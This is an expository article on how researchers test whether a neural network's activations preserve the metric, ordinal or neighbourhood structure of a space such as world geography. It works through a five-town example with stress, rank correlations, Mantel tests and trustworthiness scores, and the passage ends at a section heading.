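# Distances, rankings and neighbourhoods: when a neural network's representation counts as a map

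## What can activations preserve about a space?

A neural network processes an input through successive layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. If the input is the name of a city, the activations at a chosen layer form a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Researchers want to know how closely the arrangement of these points for many cities resembles the arrangement of the cities on the Earth.

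In the best-known attempt, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) wanted to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2, a family of language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and saved the activation at the last token (word fragment) of each name. These places form about 783 million pairs, each with a distance on the globe and a distance between activations. The activations might preserve all the distances on the globe, apart from the overall scale. They might preserve only the ranking, so that pairs farther apart on the globe are also farther apart in activation space, by any margin. Or they might keep neighbours together but lose the other distances and their ranking. People disagree about which of these findings would justify calling the activations a map.

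### Two tables for the same items

Latitude and longitude are two numbers, while an activation has thousands, none of which has to correspond to how far north a place is. There is therefore no obvious way to overlay the two arrangements, but we can compare the distances within them. One table lists the distance between every pair of places, and a second lists the distance between every pair of activations. The two tables have the same rows and columns, regardless of how many dimensions each space has.

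Neuroscientists developed the method to compare brains with each other and with computer models. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing activity patterns directly would require matching single neurons in a brain to units in a model, which is difficult and generally takes a separate experiment. Correlating the two distance tables requires no such matching. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, therefore define a representation's geometry by its distance table. *The topology of representational geometry* calls the comparison "second-order isomorphism", meaning that the relations among activations should resemble the relations among cities, even though the activation for Paris need not resemble Paris. The relational geometry of the activations is the full set of pairwise distances, without reference to any axes.

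A distance table leaves out some information about a space. A map has the same distance table as its mirror image or a copy turned upside down. Overall size is also a poor basis for comparison, because distances in activation space aren't measured in physical units such as kilometres. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates this with Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which cover very different areas of land, though that alone doesn't mean their street layouts differ.

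### Five towns and three copies

Suppose five towns, A to E, lie on a straight road at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12 km. The distances between the ten pairs of towns all differ, so there are no ties. Suppose also that three networks each represent the towns as five activations.

The scaled copy puts the towns on a line at 0, 2, 6, 14 and 24, which doubles every distance.

The root copy replaces every distance by its square root. The new distances don't fit on a line, because A to B would be 1 and B to C about 1.41, so A to C would have to be 2.41, but it is √3, or about 1.73. They do fit if each stretch of road gets its own perpendicular direction, which puts the towns at (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, √2, 0, 0), (1, √2, 2, 0) and (1, √2, 2, √5). The route from A to D then consists of perpendicular steps of 1, √2 and 2, so by Pythagoras the straight-line distance is √(1 + 2 + 4) = √7. The same calculation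 works for every pair. The five towns need all four dimensions. An older theorem of Isaac Schoenberg shows that *n* points from ordinary (Euclidean) space, with their distances raised to a power between 0 and 1, fit into *n* − 1 dimensions, and Zolotov (2017), in *Dimension of a snowflake of a finite Euclidean subspace*, proved that they never fit into *n* − 2.

The bent copy lies in a plane, with towns A to E at (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4) and (−1, 8). The road turns a corner at C and bends back to the left at D, so E ends up nearly above A.

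| Pair | Road (km) | Scaled copy | Root copy | Bent copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B–C | 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| A–C | 3 | 6 | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| C–D | 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| D–E | 5 | 10 | 2.24 | 5.66 |
| B–D | 6 | 12 | 2.45 | 4.47 |
| A–D | 7 | 14 | 2.65 | 5.00 |
| C–E | 9 | 18 | 3.00 | 8.94 |
| B–E | 11 | 22 | 3.32 | 8.25 |
| A–E | 12 | 24 | 3.46 | 8.06 |

The rows are ordered from the shortest true distance to the longest, so if a copy keeps the ranking, each value in its column is larger than the one above it.

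### Three levels of preservation

Metric preservation means that every distance between activations equals the true distance times one common factor. In symbols, a map $f$ from places to activations satisfies $\|f(x)-f(y)\| = \lambda\|x-y\|$ for some fixed $\lambda > 0$ and all pairs of places $x, y$. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) notes that when both spaces have the same number of dimensions, these maps are exactly the similarity transformations, which can shift, rotate or reflect the whole layout and enlarge or shrink it uniformly. An activation space usually has far more dimensions than the world it represents, but this changes little because the copy can lie in a flat slice of the larger space. The scaled copy preserves the metric, with $\lambda = 2$. The root copy does not, since it leaves A–B at 1 but shrinks A–E from 12 to 3.46. The bent copy reproduces the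 first four distances perfectly, but it makes D–E too long and A–E a third too short.

Ordinal preservation keeps only the ranking of distances, so one pair of places is closer together than another in the world exactly when its activations are closer together. Equivalently, a single increasing function turns every true distance into the represented one. For the root copy that function is the square root, so its column in the table increases from top to bottom. The scaled copy also preserves the ranking. The bent copy does not, because D–E moves from fifth place to seventh and the three longest distances reverse their order.

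A globe is a less artificial example. If a network stored the Earth's surface as a perfect sphere, straight lines between activations would cut through the interior. Two points a quarter of the way round the Earth from each other are about 10,000 km apart over the surface and 9,000 km apart through the interior. Opposite points are about 20,000 km apart over the surface and 12,700 km apart through the interior. The surface distance doubles between the two cases, but the straight-line distance grows only 1.41 times. Whether the network counts as metrically faithful therefore depends on which distance the researcher treats as the true one. The choice makes no difference at the ordinal level, because both measures rank the distances in the same order.

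"Any increasing function" needs two qualifications. First, some increasing functions produce tables of distances that no set of points could have. Squaring the road distances would put A and C 9 apart, but the route through B would be only 1 + 4 = 5, and a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. Second, mathematicians call order-preserving maps isotonic, and *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) notes that definitions with strict and with weak inequalities are both in use. Under a weak definition, a shorter true distance need only become a distance that is no longer than the other, so a network that sends every town to the same point satisfies it, because all its distances are zero. Ordinal preservation requires the strict definition, which excludes this collapse.

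Neighbourhood preservation is a weaker requirement still. It requires only that every item keep the same set of *k* nearest neighbours, for some chosen number *k*. The bent copy meets this requirement for *k* = 1, because A and B are still each other's nearest town, C is still nearest to B, D to C, and E to D. Beyond the first neighbour, E's ranking of the other towns has changed, from D, C, B, A on the road to D, A, B, C in the bent copy.

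That change shows up as soon as *k* is 2. The second-nearest town to D is E on the road but B in the bent copy, and the second-nearest to E is C on the road but A in the bent copy. The bent copy preserves neighbourhoods of size one but not of size two, so a claim that a network "preserves neighbourhoods" is incomplete without the size.

### How the levels imply one another

Multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so metric preservation implies ordinal preservation. Finding E's *k* nearest neighbours only requires comparing distances from E, and the full ranking includes those comparisons. Ordinal preservation therefore implies neighbourhood preservation for every *k*. Neither converse holds, because the root copy keeps the ranking but not the distances, and the bent copy keeps nearest neighbours but not the ranking.

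Preserving every item's complete neighbour list does not guarantee that the full ranking of distances is preserved. Arias-Castro distinguishes comparisons between any two pairs from comparisons between pairs that share an item, such as whether B or C is closer to E. Keeping the neighbour sets for every *k* is equivalent to keeping the comparisons that share an item. Suppose four villages lie on a line, with P at 0 km, Q at 1, R at 100 and S at 102. If P moves to −2, the order of the other three villages by distance from each village stays the same, but P–Q changes from shorter than R–S to longer.

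All this holds only for exact preservation. If D moves along the road from 7 to 7.6 km and E from 12 to 12.1, no distance changes by more than 15 per cent, which many people would call a good metric match. But D's nearest neighbour changes from C to E. A network can preserve distances closely and still get particular neighbours wrong, so the levels need separate tests.

### What "topological" can mean for a finite set of points

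Researchers often describe the neighbourhood level as topological. Topology concerns what survives continuous deformation, which means stretching and bending without tearing or gluing. *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (Cheret, Létourneau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circle and an ellipse, which differ in geometry but share a topology, and a circle and a filled disc, which differ in both.

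An experiment never records the whole circle, only finitely many activations, and finitely many separate points have no informative topology of their own. Continuity is a condition on what happens as points come arbitrarily close to one another, and five towns a kilometre or more apart never do. Any one-to-one reshuffling of the towns, such as swapping C and E, is therefore continuous in both directions. Taken literally, "this network preserves the topology of the five towns" would mean only that it gives the five towns five different activations. Chazal and Michel (2021) write in *An Introduction to Topological Data Analysis* that finite data "do not directly reveal any topological information per se". Studying topology with finite data therefore requires a substitute for arbitrary closeness, and two are in common use.

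Activations can preserve the neighbour graph, which links each item to the items near it. "Near" can mean the *k* nearest. For the towns with *k* = 1, this gives the links A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E, which match the road, and the bent copy gives the same four. "Near" can also mean within a fixed cutoff. Lin and Kriegeskorte build their graph from a distance table this way, counting all pairs below the cutoff as neighbours and no pairs above it. The bent copy preserves this kind of graph less well. At a cutoff of 5, E is linked to D on the road, but in the bent copy E has no links and D is linked to A and B as well as C.

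Lin and Kriegeskorte also show that the graph and the full distance table are the two extremes of one family of tables. They set every distance below a lower cutoff to 0 and every distance above an upper cutoff to 1, and scale the distances in between linearly. When the lower cutoff is zero and the upper cutoff is the longest distance, the table keeps all its metric information. As the two cutoffs approach each other, only the neighbour graph remains.

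The other stand-in tries every threshold instead of choosing one. One raises the threshold from zero, links each pair of points when the threshold reaches the distance between them, and records when separate pieces join. On the road, B joins A at 1 km, C joins them at 2 km, D at 4 km and E at 5 km. To detect holes as well as pieces, one also fills in every group of points that lie within the threshold of each other, with a filled triangle for three points and a solid tetrahedron for four. The resulting shape is called a Vietoris–Rips complex, and a ring of points shows up in it as a loop that stays open over a long range of thresholds. Persistent homology records the thresholds at which pieces, loops and voids appear and disappear.

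No loop opens in the road or in any of its copies, and the pieces join in the same order in all of them. They join at thresholds of 2, 4, 8 and 10 in the scaled copy; 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.24 in the root copy; and 1, 2, 4 and 5.66 in the bent copy. Ordinal preservation guarantees the same sequence, because the ranking of distances fixes the order in which links appear. Metric preservation also limits how far the thresholds can move. Cheret and colleagues derive from a known stability theorem that if no distance changes by more than ε, the recorded thresholds shift by at most ε, except that features with a span of 2ε or less may appear or disappear. In the bent copy, the largest change in distance is the 3.94 lost by A–E, but only one threshold moves, by 0.66. This shift is well below the bound, which fits their remark that preserving distances is sufficient but not necessary for preserving topology.

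One stand-in can change while the other stays the same. If R and S, the far pair of villages, move another 100 km down the line, every list of neighbours stays the same, but the threshold at which the two pairs join rises by 100 km.

### Straight lines, curved paths and decoded positions

The distances in the table above are measured in straight lines through activation space. If they are measured along the bent road instead, from town to town, A to E is 12.66, C to E is 9.66, and all ten distances are in their true order. The copy therefore fails the ordinal level in straight lines but passes it along the curve. Neuroscientists already have names for these two geometries. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about. It distinguishes the intrinsic geometry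 of the surface on which neural activity lies from the extrinsic geometry that surface has in the surrounding space, and both from decoded geometry, the layout that a downstream decoder recovers from the activity.

For artificial networks, the usual decoder is a coordinate probe, a regression (normally linear) trained to predict true coordinates from activations. Gurnee and Tegmark trained theirs to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activation for its name. Because training can amplify a few directions in activation space and ignore the rest, a probe may produce an orderly layout even when the distances among the full activations are not orderly.

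## How do tests tell exact distances from mere rankings?

Trained networks almost never meet any of the levels perfectly, so researchers have to judge how close they come. The standard tool is the Shepard diagram, a scatter plot with one point for every pair of items. The true distance goes on the horizontal axis and the distance between the two activations on the vertical axis, though some authors swap them. Five towns give ten points, but Gurnee and Tegmark's places would give 783 million, so in practice one would plot a random sample.

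### Reading a Shepard diagram

The diagram comes from psychology. Roger Shepard, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had data on which stimuli people find similar or confuse with one another. He wanted to turn the data into an arrangement of points, but nobody knew the formula linking similarity to distance. Shepard (1962), in *The Analysis of Proximities*, described a computer program that assumed only that the two were connected by some fixed monotonic function, meaning one that never changes direction. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, credits Shepard's colleague Joseph Kruskal with making this a reliable method in two papers of 1964, which defined an explicit measure of misfit called stress. In research on networks, we often know the true distances and want to find out what function, if any, leads from them to the distances among activations.

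For the scaled copy, the ten points lie on a straight line through the origin with a slope of 2. Metric preservation always gives a straight line through the origin, because every represented distance must be the same multiple of the true one. The points for the root copy lie on a curve that rises throughout but flattens, so this copy has ordinal preservation without metric preservation. In the bent copy, the first four points lie on a line and the rest scatter around it. D–E sits higher than B–D and A–D although its true distance is shorter, and the last three points fall from left to right. Because of these reversals, no increasing function maps the true distances to the represented ones, so the bent copy fails at both levels.

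PRIMER-e, which makes statistical software for ecologists, explains the difference between a line and a curve in its guide *Shepard diagrams*. In its example, two sampling sites are about 90 per cent dissimilar and another two are about 45 per cent dissimilar. A metric plot is fitted to place the first pair twice as far apart as the second, which a plot that keeps only the ranking doesn't have to do.

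For metric preservation, the line must pass through the origin as well as be straight. Suppose a fourth network adds 10 to every road distance, so that A–B becomes 11 and A–E becomes 22. Five points in four dimensions can have these distances. The diagram is a straight line, but E is now only twice as far from A as B is, whereas by road it is twelve times as far.

The range of distances matters too, because a curve can look straight over a narrow range. PRIMER-e's *Further nMDS/mMDS developments* contrasts a data set in which some sites share no species with one that covers a much narrower range of dissimilarities. Among the four longest distances in the root copy, from 7 to 12 km, the Pearson correlation between true and represented distance is 0.999. Only the intercept shows that the relationship is curved, since a line through those four points would meet the vertical axis at about 1.5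 instead of zero. Plotting logarithms on both axes also helps, because metric preservation then gives a line with a slope of 1, while the root copy gives one with a slope of one half.

### Stress and monotone regression

Kruskal's stress measures how far the points of a Shepard diagram lie from the best-fitting curve that never falls. Monotone regression, also called isotonic regression, finds that curve by averaging. For the bent copy it works as follows.

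1. List the represented distances in the order of the true ones: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.66, 4.47, 5, 8.94, 8.25, 8.06.
2. Read along the list until a value is lower than the one before it. Here 4.47 follows 5.66, so replace both with their average, 5.06.
3. Compare this average with the values on either side. The next value, 5, is lower than 5.06, so average all three, which gives 5.04.
4. Continue to the end. The last three values also merge, into 8.42.

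The fitted values are 1, 2, 3, 4, then 5.04 three times and 8.42 three times. No other sequence that never decreases comes closer to the original list in squared error. If $r_{ij}$ is the represented distance between items $i$ and $j$, and $\hat r_{ij}$ is the fitted value, then stress is

$$\frac{\sum (r_{ij}-\hat r_{ij})^2}{\sum r_{ij}^2}.$$

Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) use this form in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*. The bent copy has a stress of 1.14/320, or 0.0036, though many programs report the square root, which is 0.06 here. The scaled and root copies have zero stress.

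*Size Should Not Matter* (2024), a paper on drawings of networks, likewise measures the gap between each point and the curve along the axis of the represented distances. The calculation therefore uses the true distances only for their order.

However, a representation can get zero stress without capturing any of the road's layout, because monotone regression allows the curve to be flat. Five activations at equal distances from one another, for example, get zero stress. This matters in practice because random points in a space of thousands of dimensions tend to be almost equally far apart.

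Other kinds of stress compare the distances themselves. The most popular, normalised stress, squares the difference between each true distance $d_{ij}$ and the represented one, adds up the squares and divides by $\sum d_{ij}^2$. The score depends on the overall size of the representation, although size should not count. The bent copy scores 0.06, the root copy 0.44 and the scaled copy 1.00, so the only copy with perfect proportions gets the worst score. A network that sent all five towns to the same point would also score 1.00.

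Smelser and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a well-known data set of iris flowers, which they laid out in the plane by two established methods and once at random. Just by enlarging or shrinking the three layouts, they could produce all six possible orders from best to worst. Beyond a ninefold enlargement, the random layout had the lowest stress. Kruskal's version doesn't have this problem, because the fitted values grow with the layout and the common factor cancels.

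Their remedy is to choose the most favourable size before computing the score:

$$\min_{\alpha>0}\ \frac{\sum (d_{ij}-\alpha r_{ij})^2}{\sum d_{ij}^2}.$$

The best scaling factor is $\alpha=\sum d_{ij}r_{ij}/\sum r_{ij}^2$. This scale-normalised stress is zero exactly when the representation preserves the metric, so the scaled copy scores 0. The bent copy scores 0.032 and the root copy 0.050, so the bent copy scores better even though only the root copy keeps the ranking. After the best rescaling, the root copy still stretches A–B from 1 to 2.8 and shortens A–E from 12 to 9.6. The bent copy's errors are smaller overall, but they reverse the order of some pairs.

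### Tests that use only the ranking

Spearman's correlation replaces each distance with its rank and computes the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. Smelser and colleagues note that visualisation researchers call this the Shepard goodness score. In the bent copy, D–E, C–E and A–E are each two places out, and B–D and A–D are each one place out. The squared differences add to 14, so for ten pairs the correlation is 1 − 6 × 14/(10 × 99), or 0.915.

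Representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, correlates two distance tables, often using the same calculation. The second table can hold true distances, human similarity judgements or the activations of another network. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models. It uses ranks because earlier work had found that the angles between activations stop tracking differences in meaning once two concepts are far apart, but that their rank order is preserved.

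A Spearman correlation of 0.915 has no simple meaning in terms of towns. Counting correct comparisons is easier to interpret. Ten distances give 45 comparisons between two distances, and the bent copy gets 40 of them right. (Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the same count on a scale from −1 to 1, here 0.78.)

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, split this count into two indices. For the triplet index, they check which of two items is closer to a third, and calculate the share of these comparisons that come out the same in both spaces. The quadruplet index does the same for the distances within two pairs that have no item in common, such as A–B and C–D.

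The five towns give 30 triplet comparisons. The bent copy gets two wrong from D, because E is now farther away than B and A, and three wrong from E, because the order of its distances to C, B and A has reversed. Its triplet index is therefore 25/30, or 0.83. Another 15 comparisons are between pairs with no town in common. The bent copy gets all of these right, so its quadruplet index is 1.

The triplet index can also stay at 1 while the quadruplet index falls. This happens when village P moves away from the other three, as in the earlier example. Two of the three quadruplet comparisons fail (P–Q against R–S, and P–R against Q–S), so the quadruplet index drops to 1/3. Soares and colleagues get the same two scores from a similar arrangement, in which shrinking one of two remote clusters turns two unequal comparisons into ties. Perfect scores on both indices are therefore needed to guarantee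 that the ranking is intact, and they are sufficient because together the indices cover every comparison.

For both indices, the expected score is 0.5 if two representations are unrelated and ties are rare, whatever the number of items or dimensions. Soares and colleagues give 0.57 as an example of an easily interpreted score, since it means that 57 per cent of comparisons agree. That is a weak resemblance, because unrelated representations would agree on about 50 per cent.

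The indices also withstand outliers. If 2 per cent of the items move, however far, about 94 per cent of triplets contain none of them, so at least those comparisons stay the same. When Soares and colleagues moved 2 per cent of the items in their experiments, several widely used similarity scores fell almost to zero. Sampling also makes the indices quick to compute. By the formula of Soares and colleagues, about 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate the index to within 0.01 with 95 per cent probability, even for Gurnee and Tegmark's places, which form some 31 trillion triplets.

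### Which score supports which claim

| Score | Scaled copy | Root copy | Bent copy | A perfect score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised stress | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.06 | exact distances, including their size |
| Scale-normalised stress | 0 | 0.050 | 0.032 | metric preservation |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.987 | 0.939 | points on some rising straight line |
| Kruskal's stress | 0 | 0 | 0.0036 | no reversals, but possibly ties |
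| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.915 | ordinal preservation |
| Triplet index | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | all comparisons that share an item agree |
| Quadruplet index | 1 | 1 | 1 | all comparisons between separate pairs agree |

Perfect is 0 for the three kinds of stress and 1 for the other scores.

The Pearson correlation is the easiest of these to misread because it measures the fit to any straight line, including one that misses the origin. In the root copy, A–E falls from 12 times the length of A–B to 3.5 times, yet the correlation is 0.987, because a line that starts at 1.04 and rises by 0.21 per kilometre fits the copy well. The network that adds 10 to every distance gets a correlation of exactly 1. A claim of metric preservation therefore needs a scale-normalised stress close to zero and a Shepard diagram whose points run towards the origin.

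Spearman's correlation can't support a metric claim, because the scaled and root copies get the same score. It can support an ordinal claim, but a high value below 1 can still leave room for important errors. The bent copy scores 0.915 even though it reverses the order of the three towns farthest from E. Computing the triplet index separately for each place shows whether a network ranks distances from that place correctly, and for E the index is only 3 out of 6.

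A network can also get a good overall score when it represents distances only very coarsely. For example, if cities are spread over two equally large continents an ocean apart, a network might place them in two distant clusters, one for each continent, but arrange the cities within each cluster at random. In about half of all triplets, one of the two cities being compared is on the same continent as the starting city and the other is overseas. The network gets all of these right and half of the rest right by chance, so its triplet index is about 0.75. The quadruplet index and the Spearman correlation are also about 0.75.

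The metric scores are even more vulnerable to this problem. As the gap between continents widens in both the world and the activations, the Pearson correlation approaches 1 and scale-normalised stress approaches 0, although the network still encodes only the continent. The obvious precaution is to repeat every test within each continent.

### Euclidean, cosine or along the surface

All these scores depend on how we measure distance between activations. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, so it depends on their directions from the origin but not on their lengths. In the scaled copy, B, C, D and E all lie in the same direction, so the cosine distances among them are all zero, and A sits at the origin, so it has no direction. Cosine distance therefore shows none of the layout's structure, even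 though this is a perfect metric copy in Euclidean terms. Shifting the layout away from the origin would change the cosine distances but not the Euclidean ones.

When all activations have the same length, squared Euclidean distance is proportional to cosine distance, and for vectors of length 1 it is exactly twice as large. Both distances therefore put all pairs in the same order, so every rank test gives the same result. The Shepard diagram still changes shape, because a straight line in Euclidean distance becomes a parabola in cosine distance. Cosine distance can also make a detour shorter than the direct route. The cosine distance between directions at 0 and 90 degrees is 1, but going by way of 45 degrees takes two steps of about 0.29 each.

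Reporting more than one distance is therefore sensible. Soares and colleagues did so for three sizes of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. Agreement between images and their labels rose with model size under both distances.

If the activations lie on a curved surface, neither measure follows the curve. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to measure along the surface instead. Suppose the cosine similarity of two activations is some smooth function $g$ of the squared true distance $d^2$, with $g(0)=1$ because identical items have identical activations. For activations of length 1, the straight-line distance is then

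$$\sqrt{2-2g(d^2)}\ \approx\ \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d \quad\text{when } d \text{ is small.}$$

Short steps are proportional to true distance, whatever shape $g$ takes at longer distances. Adding up many short steps therefore gives the true length of a path, up to a choice of unit. A network could fail a metric test that uses straight-line distances but pass one that measures distances along the surface.

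The result depends on the assumption about $g$, which the root copy violates because its distances rise too steeply near zero. The steps from A to E add up to 6.65 with five towns, and the total would grow without limit as more towns were added along the road.

In practice, we estimate distance along the surface by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. With one neighbour per town, the links in the bent copy follow the road. The copy's Spearman correlation rises from 0.915 to 1, and its scale-normalised stress falls from 0.032 to about 0.001. With two neighbours per town, a new link connects E directly to A. The distances from E to A, B and C become 8.06, 9.06 and 9.66, which puts the three towns in reverse order again. A conclusion based on surface distances should hold for several neighbourhood sizes before we rely on it.

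### Why pairs need a permutation test

The ten road distances come from only five towns. If the activation for E moves, four activation distances change at once, so the points in a Shepard diagram are not independent observations. The usual significance formula for a correlation assumes independence. For the bent copy's correlation of 0.915, it would give a probability of about 0.0001 that a correlation at least this high would arise by chance.

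The usual solution is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967. It keeps one distance table fixed and shuffles the names of the items in the other, so that whole rows and columns move together. This breaks the match between items while preserving the dependence among pairs. The test recomputes the correlation after every shuffle and counts how often it is at least as high as the original. Five towns allow 120 assignments of names, including the correct one. For the bent copy, none of the other 119 reaches the original correlation of 0.915, and the closest, which swaps A and B, gives 0.903. The probability is therefore 1/120, or about 0.008, which is the lowest possible with five items.

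Cowley and colleagues faced the same limit when they studied how Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, represents 18 words and phrases for states of water, such as "slush" and "boiling water". A list of six words allows only 720 assignments, so they pooled three lists. They took the difference between the vectors of two concepts on the same list, such as icy and boiling water, and matched it with the difference between the vectors for the corresponding temperatures, in this case 1 °C and 100 °C. The cosine distances among the 49 water differences had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with those among the corresponding temperature differences.

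Shuffled names, however, still gave an average correlation of 0.31, because two differences that share an endpoint, such as icy to boiling and cold to boiling, resemble each other in both tables whatever the names. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore have been no evidence of a match. The 0.62 was well above the shuffles' 95th percentile of 0.41. When Cowley and colleagues tested analogies such as argument and war, the 95th percentile ranged from 0.54 to 0.87.

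A network can pass a Mantel test without reaching any of the three levels, because passing shows only that the two layouts are related. In *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity*, Raju (2026) applied the test to recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, in two kinds of bird. The test used the Spearman correlation between physical distance and cosine distance in neural activity. Chickadees, which hide food in thousands of places, averaged 0.420, and zebra finches, which don't hide food, averaged 0.230. Both averages are far below 1, the value for a perfectly preserved ranking. Yet all 39 chickadee sessions and all eight finch sessions passed the test, even though Raju describes the finches' neural code as a disorganised "mist".

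## How is the preservation of neighbourhoods measured?

Correlations and stress depend on every pair of items, so errors among distant pairs can worsen them even if every item keeps its closest neighbours. Neighbourhood tests use only each item's *k* nearest neighbours. A network can add a false neighbour, whose activation is among the *k* nearest although the item is farther away in the world. It can also lose a true neighbour by placing its activation outside the *k* nearest.

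### Trustworthiness and continuity

The standard scores for these mistakes date from 2001. Venna and Kaski (2005), in *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity*, use them to judge how well a flat picture shows data with many dimensions. For networks, the world takes the place of the original data and the activations take the place of the picture. With $N$ items, trustworthiness is

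$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\ \sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

Here $U_k(i)$ is the set of false neighbours of item $i$, and $r(i,j)$ is the true rank of $j$ among the items around $i$, with 1 for the nearest. Continuity penalises lost neighbours, $V_k(i)$, by their rank $\hat r(i,j)$ among the activations:

$$C(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\ \sum_{j\in V_k(i)}\bigl(\hat r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

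The penalty for each mistake is the number of ranks by which the item falls outside the neighbourhood. If a network puts Lyon among the ten nearest cities to Paris when it is really eleventh, the penalty is 1, but if it puts Sydney there, the penalty is in the thousands. The fraction in front of the sums makes the score 0 in the worst case, when every ranking is reversed. When neighbourhoods contain at least half of all items, fewer items are left outside to be wrongly included, so the denominator changes. Lee and Verleysen give it as $N(N-k)(N-k-1)$ in *Quality assessment of nonlinear dimensionality reduction based on K-ary neighborhoods*.

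In the bent copy, every town keeps its nearest neighbour, so both scores are 1 when *k* = 1. When *k* = 2, D and E each gain one false neighbour and lose one true one. D gains B, which is really its third-nearest town (a penalty of 1), and E gains A, which is really its fourth-nearest (a penalty of 2). The denominator is 5 × 2 × 3 = 30, so trustworthiness is 1 − 2 × 3/30 = 0.80. D loses E, and E loses C. Each lost neighbour falls to fourth-nearest among the activations (a penalty of 2), so continuity is 1 − 2 × 4/30, or about 0.73.

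The weights are essential because a false neighbour replaces every lost one, so the two kinds of mistake are always equal in number. Lee and Verleysen point out that without weights the two scores would always be identical. They also caution against reading either score as a percentage of correct neighbours.

Continuity and trustworthiness can differ when a layout tears or crushes the original. Lespinats and Aupetit (2010), in *Mapping without visualizing local default is nonsense*, give the flat world map as an example of tearing, since it cuts the globe open at the Pacific and the poles. Places on either side of the cut are no longer neighbours on the map, which lowers continuity. Squashing the globe flat would instead make false neighbours of places on opposite sides, which would lower trustworthiness. Lee and Verleysen flattened 1,000 points from a hollow sphere with one method known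 to tear and another known to crush, and could distinguish the two methods by their scores.

Any flat picture of a sphere must contain some mixture of these errors. Venna and Kaski built a method with an adjustable setting for the mixture. At one extreme, it splits a sphere into roughly two discs, and moving the setting away from there pulls the torn edges back together. A network doesn't face this constraint, because a globe fits into three dimensions and an activation space has thousands. If the scores come from the full activations, a low score can't be due to too few dimensions. If researchers instead score a projection of the activations onto a plane, the result also includes the projection's errors.

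Lespinats and Aupetit also compute both scores for each item separately, and each overall score is the average across items. In the bent copy with *k* = 2, towns A, B and C score 1 on both. D scores 0.67 for trustworthiness and E scores 0.33, and both towns score 0.33 for continuity. For a real network, a map of these local scores would show whether the errors are spread across the world or concentrated in one region.

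### Larger neighbourhoods and the chance level

The bent copy does worse as the neighbourhood grows. With *k* = 4, all the other towns are neighbours, so the test can't detect any differences.

| *k* | Trustworthiness | Continuity | Both by chance | Shared neighbours | Shared by chance | Shared minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
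| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The chance columns give the average for neighbours drawn at random. A network with no knowledge of the world would get a trustworthiness of 0.5. Venna and Kaski also found values of about 0.5 for random neighbourhoods in their data sets, which had 1,000 or more items. This chance level stays near 0.5 until the neighbourhood contains half of all items, then falls towards zero. Venna and Kaski also plotted the average of 100 random linear projections. This comparison is relevant to networks because a random projection of the input can keep some of the input's neighbourhoods without any training.

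The column of shared neighbours gives the fraction of each town's true neighbours that are also its neighbours in the bent copy. It rises from 0.80 to 0.87 between *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, even though the two other scores fall. Larger sets overlap more whatever they contain, because two random sets of *k* items out of $N-1$ have $k^2/(N-1)$ items in common on average. The local continuity meta-criterion, which Lee and Verleysen credit to Chen and Buja (2006), subtracts this baseline:

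$$\mathrm{LCMC}(k)=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_i |\text{shared neighbours of } i|-\frac{k}{N-1}.$$

The last column of the table shows the result. A score of zero now means chance for every *k*, but the maximum still varies. A perfect copy gets only 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 for the three sizes. Dividing the bent copy's scores by these maxima gives 1, 0.60 and 0.47, which we can compare across sizes.

Subtracting chance matters most when a network's representation captures only rough location. The network in the earlier example separates two continents but arranges the cities within each at random. With 1,000 cities and *k* = 10, trustworthiness and continuity are both about 0.76, because false neighbours come from the right continent and so avoid the largest penalties. But only about 2 per cent of the true neighbours are among the ten nearest activations, compared with 1 per cent by chance, so the meta-criterion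 is 0.01. A representation can therefore have a trustworthiness of 0.76 but contain almost no information about which cities are nearest to each other. Reporting the meta-criterion as well would reveal this.

These measures also require a choice of *k*. Venna and Kaski favour small neighbourhoods because people usually inspect about ten points around the one that interests them. Another option is to plot the scores for many values of *k*. *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues, 2011) describes how Lee and Verleysen summarise such a curve. They find the *k* at which the meta-criterion peaks, then average the share of common neighbours up to that *k* for a local score and from that *k* onward for a global score.

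### The co-ranking matrix

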